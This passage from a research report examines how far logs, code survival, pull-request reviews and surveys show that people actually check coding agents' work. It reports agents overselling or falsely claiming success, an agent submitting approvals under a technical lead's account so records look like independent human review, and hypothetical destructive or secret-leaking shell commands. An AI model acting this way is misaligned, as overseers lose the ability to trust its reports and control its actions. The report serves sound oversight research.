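None of this gives a catch rate, even if a complaint after the event counts as a catch. The calculation would be

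catch rate = 16,118 ÷ (16,118 + problems that drew no complaint)

and the second number in the denominator is unknown. If there were about 1,800 such problems, developers caught 90%. If there were about 145,000, they caught 10%. The conversations would contain the same complaints in both cases.

The missing problems aren't a random sample either. Tang and colleagues note that developers are more likely to object explicitly when an agent breaks a rule or does too much, whereas they may fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it. Developers noticed those small errors, so leaving them out makes users look less attentive than they were. Leaving out errors that nobody noticed makes users look more attentive than they were. This is clearest with false reports of success, which the study counts only if the developer found out they were false, so more convincing reports are less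 likely to be counted.

Among the 1,504 episodes whose resolution was visible, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after pushback, and 3% with the agent correcting itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but the study's definition of an episode also makes a high share of fixes after pushback almost inevitable. If an agent repairs its own error before the developer comments, there is usually no pushback and so no episode.

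Comparisons over time and between tools have the same weakness. Misalignments per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which could mean that agents improved or that developers read less of their output. The rate was also higher in code editors (0.132 per turn) than in command-line tools (0.051). Tang and colleagues link this to closer collaboration in editors and broader delegation on the command line, but developers in an editor may also see more of the code and so notice more of its problems.

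To estimate a catch rate, researchers need a list of errors that doesn't depend on users' complaints. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that looked for misbehaviour in the SWE-chat sessions and found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of them. Researchers could count how many of those users objected, which would give a catch rate for one kind of error, but only for cases visible in a transcript. It would leave out a bug that surfaces only when the code runs months later.

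### Experienced developers who accept more

A study of Cursor users contrasts with Anthropic's interruption data. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago (2025) found that experienced developers accept more of the code that agents write. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's newsletter about the study, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the usage data covered 86,665 developers. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) had a 6% higher acceptance rate, and the pattern held after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocompletion, less experienced workers accepted more.

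Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote any code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. This suggests that experienced developers accept more because they give better instructions and get code closer to what they wanted.

The explanations for Anthropic's result may also apply to this one. Users may be objecting at a different point, as they do when they turn off prompts. A developer who rejects a bad plan has less reason to reject the code that follows, so her acceptance rate rises even though she objects just as often. The evidence on planning fits this explanation well.

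Differences in the work may also affect acceptance and interruption rates. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that experienced developers made different kinds of requests, with more planning. Controlling for role and seniority doesn't make those requests comparable. If experienced developers take on harder tasks, that would help explain a higher interruption rate, but it would make their higher acceptance rate more surprising, because harder tasks should lead to more rejected code.

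Selection could also raise acceptance. Experienced developers who disliked the agent's code may have gone back to writing their own, leaving those who found it useful. Following the same developers over time would help test this, as it would for Claude Code.

It's also possible that experienced developers trust the agent more and read less. Sarkar's data on whole organisations are somewhat reassuring. After the agent became the default way of generating code, the number of code changes merged each week rose by 39%, with no significant change in the share that developers later reverted. But that comparison is between 24 organisations with access to Cursor and eight without, so it doesn't show whether experienced developers in particular were accepting good code.

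The designers' acceptance rate is another reason not to equate acceptance with good judgment. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did, although they probably have less training in finding its faults. Developers with more programming experience also accepted code more often. They may have done so because they had specified it well and could see that it was right, while designers may have accepted it because they couldn't see what was wrong with it.

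## What do later edits, reverts and surviving code show?

Users who think an agent's code is bad can correct it themselves or leave it out of the commit without telling the agent, and the project's files will show that they did. Code survival therefore captures some objections that interruptions and complaints miss. But it is a poor measure of checking, because code also survives when nobody reads it.

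The most detailed public evidence comes from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions published by Baumann and colleagues. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). The developers had opted into a logging tool, made by the company Entire, that saves each session's transcript and links it to the resulting commits. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

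### Following a line to the commit

Baumann and colleagues replay the session to find out who wrote each line. They start with the files from before the agent's changes, apply its edits one by one, and label every new line as the agent's. They then compare the result with the committed version.

Coding efficiency is the share of all lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself, that reached the commit. The code survival rate is the share of lines present when the agent finished that reached the commit.

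Suppose an agent writes 100 lines to fix the discount calculation in an online shop. The programmer reads them, notices that the discount applies twice, and tells the agent, which replaces 40 lines. The agent has now written 140 lines, of which 100 remain. If she commits 90 of those, coding efficiency is 64% (90 of 140) and the survival rate is 90% (90 of 100). Only coding efficiency is lower because of the error she caught, and it would be just as low if the agent had replaced the 40 lines after a failed test, without her reading the code.

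Baumann and colleagues write that agents typically overwrite their own code after a user objects. Transcripts can help test this claim. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, uses the agent's transcripts to separate changes that followed a failed test from changes the agent made proactively.

| Sessions in SWE-chat | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate |
|---|---|---|
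| All sessions with agent-written code | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| User and agent both wrote committed code | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Agent wrote nearly all the committed code | 65.0% | 69.9% |

Across all these sessions, users left out 29.8% of the lines that agents wrote, agents replaced 8.1% themselves, and users overwrote only about 3% by hand. A product that counted only hand corrections would miss most of the code that users rejected.

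More of the agent's code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues caution that this could reflect "genuinely better-targeted agent output" or "lower user scrutiny". Part of the gap may also come from how they define the groups. If a user replaces five of 100 lines with her own, the agent has written 95% of the committed code, and the session counts as joint work. Some sessions therefore drop out of the agent-dominated group because the user corrected the code.

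In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in nearly half of turns regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote, so users in agent-dominated sessions were still involved. But pushback doesn't show that they read the code, since a user can report that a page won't load without reading any. The pushback figure is approximate because the model that labelled the messages agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in only 79% of test cases.

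### Missing sessions and automatic commits

SWE-chat misses some of the clearest rejections, because a user who abandons everything the agent wrote doesn't commit the session's log, and the session never enters the data. If such sessions contained a tenth of all agent-written lines, true coding efficiency would be about 53%, not 59.4%. Baumann and colleagues could also match lines unambiguously to only 47.7% of the sessions they did have.

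Code that a user rewrites or moves to another file can look like a deletion, but this is a smaller problem. When the researchers examined 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Coding efficiency rose by 15 points in five months, from 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat in April 2026. Agents may well have improved, but less careful users would also raise the figure. The later figure describes different people using a different mix of products, because the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

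A commit may not involve a decision by the user. In SWE-chat, the agent's last action in a turn is most often a Git or GitHub command, such as one that commits or uploads its work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. These developers may still read the changes before asking for a commit, or afterwards in a pull request, so the newsletter goes too far in concluding that they no longer personally check the code. But when an agent automatically commits whatever it writes, nearly all of its code will survive to the commit, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

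### Vulnerabilities in surviving code

Baumann and colleagues also looked for security problems in the committed code. They ran Semgrep, which searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the new findings in the changed files.

Commits from agent-dominated sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in joint work and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Agent-dominated sessions had the highest survival rate, but their vulnerability rate was about 3.8 times that of human-written code. Vulnerable lines that reach the commit raise the survival rate as much as good ones do.

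Survival would hardly change even if users caught every vulnerability. At an efficiency of 65%, an agent writes about 1,540 lines for every 1,000 that users commit. If each vulnerability took up one line and users removed them all, efficiency would fall from 65.00% to 64.97%. A few users dropping a feature they no longer want would lower it much more.

The comparison doesn't prove that users in agent-dominated sessions checked less. Agents may introduce more vulnerabilities than people do, so the same amount of checking would leave more in the code. The projects may also differ. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of the findings, one for GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other routine jobs, and one for file paths in JavaScript. People who use agents to set up GitHub Actions would get more findings of the first kind, however carefully they read the code.

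Differences in commit size may also distort the comparison. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so agent-dominated sessions can have supplied no more than about 6% of the lines, although they made up 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must therefore be much larger on average. If they include bulky files with little for Semgrep to flag, such as data, the human-only rate per line would be lower than the rate for ordinary human-written code.

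### How the same record can arise

An edit, a revert or an untouched line can each have several causes. The table returns to the discount calculation.

| What happened | What the project's history shows | Did the programmer check the code before committing it? |
|---|---|---|
| She read it, found an error and corrected it | The corrected code only | Yes |
| A test failed, and the agent replaced the code | The replacement only | Not necessarily |
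| A customer reported a wrong price a month later | A later edit or revert | Perhaps, but she missed the error |
| The shop stopped offering discounts | A later deletion | Unknown |
| She read it and found nothing wrong | An untouched line | Yes |
| She never opened the file | An untouched line | No |

In the first two cases, the change came before the commit, so it could appear only in a session log. The last two cases look the same in every record.

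An untouched line may also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them didn't show that the fix worked.

Most later edits to agent-written code don't show that an earlier reader missed something. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. Rahman and colleagues note that a modification "does not imply a defect". Of the commits that later changed agent-written code, 35.6% corrected faults and 38.3% made improvements or added features.

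Even these percentages are uncertain, because the researchers inferred the purpose of each change from keywords in its description. When they let keywords match inside longer words, "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive changes to agent code from about 4% to 29.7%.

Counting every later fix to the same file would also exaggerate how often agents' changes went wrong. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes within 30 days of 4,505 merged agent pull requests. For 22.9% of the pull requests, a later fix touched at least one of the same files. After people and a language model compared the changes, only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that addressed the original change. The same agent opened 69.6% of these verified fixes, but that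 doesn't show who noticed the problem, because a user may have found the bug and asked the agent to fix it.

### How long to wait

Companies that make coding tools also measure code survival, as Cursor does with its "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, treat it as a measure of quality, because it falls when users have to adjust the code or ask the agent to fix it. This is reasonable for comparing two versions of an agent in a randomised test, because users of each version should be equally careful on average. But a high Keep Rate doesn't show that users read the code, since a user who never looks for faults has less reason to change anything.

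The result also depends on what counts as a change. Visual Studio Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists two survival scores for edits, one based on how similar the text remains and the other on whether the edit has been reverted. Renaming every variable in the edited code would lower the first score but probably not the second.

A short window misses most changes. In *Will It Survive?*, the lines that later commits changed had lasted a median of about 40 days. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), reports that 8.3% of lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code had changed within 14 days of merging, and 24.1% by the end of 2025, at least five months after the merge. A two-week window would miss about two thirds of those changes. A longer window catches more bugs that surface late, but also more changes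 of plan that have nothing to do with how carefully anyone read the original code.

The choice of which files to include and how to weight lines can matter even more. About a third of the human-written lines in this dataset were in copied libraries or generated files, which projects often replace in bulk. When the researchers included these files and counted every line equally, the share of human-written lines that later changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the share for agents stayed at about 23%. Anyone who took survival as a sign of careful review could conclude that people had reviewed the agents' code far better, when projects had only updated their libraries.

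*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* shows that comparisons between human code and code from one agent, Devin, can depend on whether each line is treated as independent. When the researchers made that assumption, 15 of 22 analyses showed that projects changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce.

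A product's own log misses edits made outside the product. SWE-chat can capture those made before the commit, because it compares the agent's output with the committed files. But if a user and the agent change the same file at the same time, its replay may attribute some lines to the wrong author.

### Does reviewed code last longer?

Careful checking should lower the share of an agent's code that survives to the commit and raise the share of committed code that lasts. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, ten of them faulty. A careful user removes the ten and commits 90, all of which last. A careless user commits all 100, and someone replaces the ten faulty lines over the following months. The careful user's survival rate is 90% at the commit and 100% afterwards, and the careless user's is 100% and then 90%. A high survival rate can therefore be evidence for or against checking, depending on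 whether it covers the period before or after the commit.

Some 2026 studies compare review records with what happens to code after it is merged. One of them, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), tracked agent and human code in 182 repositories. For each rise of ten percentage points in the share of changes that a project merged without review, the maintenance burden of its agent code was about 6% higher on average.

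We would expect this if review catches faults that someone would otherwise have to repair later. But this compares different projects, and those that skip review may be less careful in other ways. Weaker testing and more neglected maintenance were also associated with a higher burden, though neither association was statistically significant.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the association between review and later fixes can reverse within projects. Across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within the same project, and after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Review probably didn't cause the faults, since difficult changes are likely to get more discussion and contain more bugs. This can make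 review look harmful when pull requests are compared within a project. Comparisons between projects can mix the effect of review with other differences between the projects.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that Copilot's pull requests drew the most human reviews and requests for changes, but Claude Code's had the fewest follow-up commits for their size. The agents may have worked on different tasks, so these results are weak evidence about whether review helps.

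Following one organisation over time avoids some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If reverts were a sensitive measure of checking, the revert rate should have risen, but it fell slightly.

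There are several possible reasons. Automated review spread from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, so software may have caught faults that people used to catch. The agents' code may also have improved. Or people may have stopped catching faults that rarely lead to a revert, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. He et al. warn that reverts and later fixes do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the code, so a team that reads less code may revert less.

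The revert rate can fall even while reverts become more common. The researchers estimate that AI use increased reverts per developer by 40% but all pull requests by 80%, so reverts' share of pull requests fell by about a fifth.

### Actions that leave no code behind

Only 16.3% of the almost two million tool calls in SWE-chat use the tools for editing and writing files. Many of the others are harmless, such as reading a file or searching for a word, but more than 45% are shell commands, which can delete data or contact other systems without changing a line of the project's code.

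Suppose the agent corrects the discount calculation and also runs `bash scripts/reset_db.sh`, which empties the team's database. The programmer commits the correction and nobody ever needs to change it, so code survival is 100%. Reverting the commit would undo the discount fix without restoring the data.

Edit logs can be even more misleading when an agent exposes a secret. If an agent writes a password into a file and uploads it to a public repository, the programmer can delete the line ten minutes later. The log would show a prompt correction, which looks like good oversight, but the password remains in the project's history, and someone may already have copied it. If the agent instead sends the password to an outside service through a shell command, there may be no line to delete.

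Agents that handle email produce no code either, so these measures don't apply to them. The closest equivalent to an edit might be an apology or a corrected invoice, but the user may send it from another program or apologize by phone, and the agent's telemetry won't record that.

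## What do pull-request records show about who read the change?

Much of the code that agents write goes through a pull request before it is merged. For each review, GitHub records the reviewer's account, the version of the code, the verdict, the time and any comments. Many projects are public, so researchers can study thousands of reviewers without access to a company's telemetry.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who review agents' code gradually start approving it out of habit. Its evidence does not establish this, because better code or a heavier workload would leave much the same pull-request records. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) raises the more basic problem that an agent may have given the approval.

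### The same reviewers, early and late

Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They selected the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, then compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

Comparing reviewers with themselves guards against changes in who is reviewing, a protection that Anthropic's figures on interruptions don't have.

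Reviewers approved in 30.1% of their early reviews and 36.8% of their late ones. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same 400 people, describes the shift as small.

These rates are far below the 97% for Claude Code's prompts, partly because Yu and colleagues divide approvals by all reviews, including those that request changes or only comment. The table compares the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. The comment-only share was calculated by subtraction.

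| Type of review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |

Excluding comment-only reviews, the approval rate rose clearly, from 71% at first to 88% by the end. But about nine of the 14.5 points in the table's top row come from the drop in comment-only reviews, which may just mean fewer rounds of revision. A reviewer who comments on a pull request twice and then approves it has approved in one review out of three, compared with one out of two if the agent gets it right after one comment. She accepts the pull request in both cases and may read it equally carefully.

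### The comparison with human-written pull requests

Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written, from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human-written code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' code.

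If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they should have approved more human-written code too. The comparison is decent evidence that something changed about agents' pull requests in particular. It can't show whether the code improved or reviewers read it less carefully, because either would raise the approval rate for agents without changing the rate for people.

This comparison is also looser than the one between early and late reviews. It pools everyone's reviews by month, because only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods to be followed individually. Some of the pull requests labelled "human" were also created by bots or AI agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 such pull requests from AIDev, leaving 5,574, so they seem to have started from the same 6,618. This mislabelling probably made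 the two groups look more alike, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Yu and colleagues tested whether better agents were responsible by modelling each reviewer's approvals using both the reviewer's experience and the date. Experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did. This is some evidence that better agents were not responsible, since new versions arrive on particular dates and their effect should appear as an effect of date. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the model can't separate the two effects well.

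Experience can also improve the code itself. People often review work they assigned to the agent themselves, and they learn which tasks it can handle and how to describe them. Their twentieth pull request may deserve approval more than their first, even if the agent hasn't changed. The typical size of the pull requests stayed flat, but size is a poor indicator of whether the code is correct.

### What fewer comments mean

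The evidence for habituation is mainly that reviewers commented less over time. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, the average number of inline comments (those attached to particular lines of code) fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more (correlation −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that this drop points to habit, because reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting the code as closely.

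However, the number of comments depends on objections as well as effort, and people usually have fewer objections to code they approve. Suppose that approvals never include inline comments and that all other reviews average 1.4. The share of reviews that weren't approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, which would lower the average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81. That would account for almost the entire fall to 0.79, even though reviewers in this example comment as much as before on code they don't approve. Real approvals do sometimes include comments, so the true effect is smaller. The correlation has the same weakness, because anyone who approves more will tend to comment less, whatever the reason.

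In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and reviewers referred to specific code and suggested specific actions about as often as before. We would expect shorter and vaguer comments if reviewers were being careless, so this fits the idea that they had less to object to. It doesn't rule out skimming, since someone who skims can still write a precise comment about the one fault she notices.

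Duma and colleagues found that 26% to 28% of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, rather than reviews. On human-written pull requests, the share was 1.6%. Until August 2025, Copilot could also treat an ordinary remark as a command. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) then announced that Copilot would respond only to comments that mention it by name. All the reviews in *Habituation at the Gate* came before this change, so some reviewers may have commented less to avoid setting off unwanted edits. When four agents were analysed separately, the rise in approval was statistically distinguishable from zero only for Copilot.

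A reviewer can also read a change carefully and write nothing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. Duma and colleagues treat pull requests without comments as unreviewed, but acknowledge that someone may have approved them without commenting. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' and 30.8% of human-written ones, so a lack of visible human review isn't specific to agents' code.

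### Delay and workload

The median time from the opening of a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. This increase doesn't show whether reviewers read more carefully or whether, as Yu and colleagues think, pull requests spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time on them. Like dwell time, the figure includes all the time when nobody was reading. It is also measured from when the pull request opens, so the delay before a second review includes the time the agent spent on revisions.

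Splitting the delay into phases helps a little. At a software company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for their first human review than similar pull requests, and took about 20% longer to get from that review to the merge. But the time between first review and merge still includes periods when the reviewer was waiting for a reply or doing something else.

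The same study provides good evidence that workload alone can change review records. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. If a reviewer keeps commenting in three reviews a month while her approvals without a comment rise from three to six, the share of her reviews with comments falls from 50% to 33%.

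Comments have also become sparser on pull requests with no signs of AI use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source projects run by AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest, which include some AI-written code because AI use often leaves no trace. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If people wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would drop to 35% of its earlier level, so a fixed capacity for commenting could explain a fall of this size.

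Reviewers may also be looking for different things. In a survey at a large software company (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*), 71% of the 322 developers who answered the question said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. One general remark about the design can replace several comments on individual lines. But developers in the study also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, so a heavier workload can reduce checking as well as comments.

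### Habit or earned trust?

In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If the agents' code then turned out better than they expected, they would have good reason to approve more of it.

They would also have good reason to read it less closely, which is a problem for the argument from comments. A programmer who has merged fifty sound fixes from a colleague will probably read the next one faster, and may be right to. We would therefore expect both habit and earned trust to reduce effort.

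When the risk rises, because an agent starts making more mistakes or changes the payment code instead of the documentation, a reviewer with well-founded trust should slow down, while one acting out of habit would carry on as before. Researchers could test this by comparing experienced reviewers' verdicts at different levels of risk, as they could with users' refusals of commands.

Researchers could also check how often merged code turns out to be faulty. Suppose agents submit faulty code at a constant rate, but the share of approved pull requests that turn out to be faulty rises from 10% to 20% as reviewers gain experience. That would be strong evidence of worse checking. If the share stayed at 10%, the extra approvals would look justified. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*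 calls defect rates after merging the cleanest test.

Habituation remains plausible. The records show that reviewers came to treat agents' pull requests differently, but not that they missed more faults.

### Approvals submitted by an agent

All these studies treat a review from a person's account as that person's review. Manji's paper shows how this can be wrong. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, and works with two engineers. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a firm protects its clients' data, and planned to show the auditor that every change had approval from an account other than the author's.

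Between October 3 and October 16, 2026, the team and its agents merged 263 pull requests into the main version of the code, not counting those from a bot that updates libraries. All 263 met the approval rule.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
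| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's | 71 |

For 71 merges, or 27%, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions under the lead's GitHub login, and one of them reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. GitHub recorded this as an ordinary approval by the lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also had markers showing that an agent had worked on it. The record for those 57 showed one person checking another's work, although an agent had helped to write the code and an agent had submitted the approval.

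Manji established this by matching GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agent sessions. The transcripts show that a session issued the approval command, but not who decided to approve.

When an engineer opens a pull request that corrects the discount calculation in an online shop, Manji might read the change, decide it's right and tell the session to approve it, or might let the session review the change and decide whether to approve it. If the change is approved, the session issues the same command in both cases, and GitHub stores the same account, version, verdict and time. Even an instruction to approve wouldn't prove that Manji had read the code, because Manji might have relied on the agent's summary.

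Both kinds of approval occurred at Bashi AI, and Manji kept no record of which were which. The paper therefore describes the 71 approvals only as ones "whose decider cannot be established", and doesn't claim that the changes were merged without a human decision.

### What the two engineers read

The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts. Lacking transcripts from their computers, Manji asked the engineers what they do. On a scale from 1 to 5, one engineer gave a 3 and the other a 4 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line.

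The engineer who gave a 3 also uses agents to review. The agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer reads their findings and the final review text, then decides whether to approve. This can be real checking, because the engineer also tests the findings against real data. But as Manji points out, someone who works from an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

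Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although the project's automated checks had passed. There were only two engineers, and their manager asked the questions, so their answers illustrate what an approval can involve but are weak evidence of how common that is.

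Their account also makes written comments a less reliable sign of effort. On October 14, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Together, the pull requests changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. The record doesn't show whether the engineer studied the code beforehand or relied on reviews that agents drafted, so counting comments could overstate how diligent the review was.

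Some approvals involve no new reading because the reviewer has already read the same changes. On the main branch at Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled an approval if the code changed afterwards, so the reviewer had to approve again. Of the 106 approvals cancelled between September 28 and October 16, 29 were cancelled because someone had updated the pull request with the latest main code. One engineer described approving again after such an update as "close to zero effort" when the proposed changes were the same. Counting these repeats as separate reviews increases the number of quick approvals without comments, even if the engineer read everything the first time.

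### Conditional approvals

A record can also fail to show careful checking. On October 16, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional verdict, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. Both pull requests were merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them separately.

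The engineer checked the change well enough to find a problem, but the recorded approval looks the same as one from someone who never opened the files. The problem was merged anyway, because the rule counted the approval and ignored the condition attached to it. A request for changes would have blocked the merge. Analysts who only count verdicts would miss conditions like this, but those who have the text of the reviews could search approvals for them.

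### Was the approver a person?

An analyst has to establish that an approver was a person before asking whether that person read the change. Suppose that the engineers personally decided on all 192 of their approvals, and that people read the change in 90% of the approvals they decide on. If Manji personally decided on the other 71, a person read 90% of the 263 changes. If the agent decided on all 71, a person read only 66%. Better evidence about how carefully people read wouldn't narrow this range, because it wouldn't show who decided on those 71.

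The account name on a pull request often can't show who read the change. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools and found that people kept almost all the authority to merge. They classified an account as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot", and as human otherwise. A merge that an agent performs through a person's account therefore counts as human. They note that when a merge is visibly automated, the log shows who executed it but not who decided on it. At Bashi AI, the same uncertainty applied to actions that looked human.

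Data cleaning only partly solves this. Duma and colleagues found 588 comments on agents' pull requests that AIDev had wrongly attributed to people. They looked for accounts with bot-like names and then inspected them by hand. This method wouldn't reveal an agent using a colleague's login. If the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* had gradually let agents review under their logins, their approvals might have risen and their comments fallen without any change in how they read. There is no evidence that this happened in early 2025, but a similar study of late 2026 would need to rule it out.

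An approval is easier to interpret when an agent submits it under its own name. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires, but this is off by default. Analysts can exclude these approvals when they study human review.

Even when a person approved a change, it may be unclear whether they were independent of its author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* considers someone who asks an agent for a change and then reviews the result. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool.

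Manji recommends giving agents their own GitHub identities and counting only approvals from accounts that agents can't use. Such an approval would show that a person had accepted the change, but not that they had read it. One engineer at Bashi AI, for example, leaves the line-by-line reading to agents.

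## Do users say they check what they approve, and could they?

Approval records don't show whether anyone read the action, so researchers have also asked users. In two studies from autumn 2026, many software practitioners said they approve agents' actions without looking closely. Even users who read an approval prompt carefully may be unable to tell a bad action from a good one, because the prompt often shows a command without showing what it will do.

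### How often developers approve without close review

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It asked how often they had approved each of seven types of action without close review during the past month or their last typical month. Of these developers, 64% said they had often done so for at least one type.

The shares for single types were lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The 64% is higher because it includes every developer who often skips close review for at least one of the seven types. If the answers for different types were unrelated, even a rate of 21% for each would bring the total to about 81% (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual total is lower, so the developers who skip close review probably tend to do so for several types. About a third don't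 often skip it for any type.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Just over half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Those who said this were about as likely as the others to approve actions without close review.

| | Often approve at least one type of action without close review | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all agent code | 64 (61%) | 41 | 105 |
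| Other developers | 65 (67%) | 32 | 97 |

The difference between 61% and 67% is not statistically significant, but the survey is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. If the true share among the other developers is 67%, the share among careful code reviewers could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, given the survey's margin of error. Even at 45%, nearly half of the careful reviewers would often let some type of action through without close review.

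Careful code review is therefore weak evidence that someone checks actions. Of all 202 developers in the table, 36% don't often skip close review for any type of action, compared with 39% of the careful code reviewers. Careful code review is only 1.13 times as common among developers who don't often skip close review of actions as among the rest (the likelihood ratio).

Reviewing code also differs from answering an approval prompt. A reviewer examines code that already exists and can return to it later, whereas someone answering a prompt has to predict, in the middle of a task, what an action will do. The action's effects may never appear in the code. A company therefore can't conclude from thorough human review of its pull requests that its developers also check the commands their agents run. Consistent with this difference, 56% of the developers inspect diffs, but only 20% log or audit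 what their agents do.

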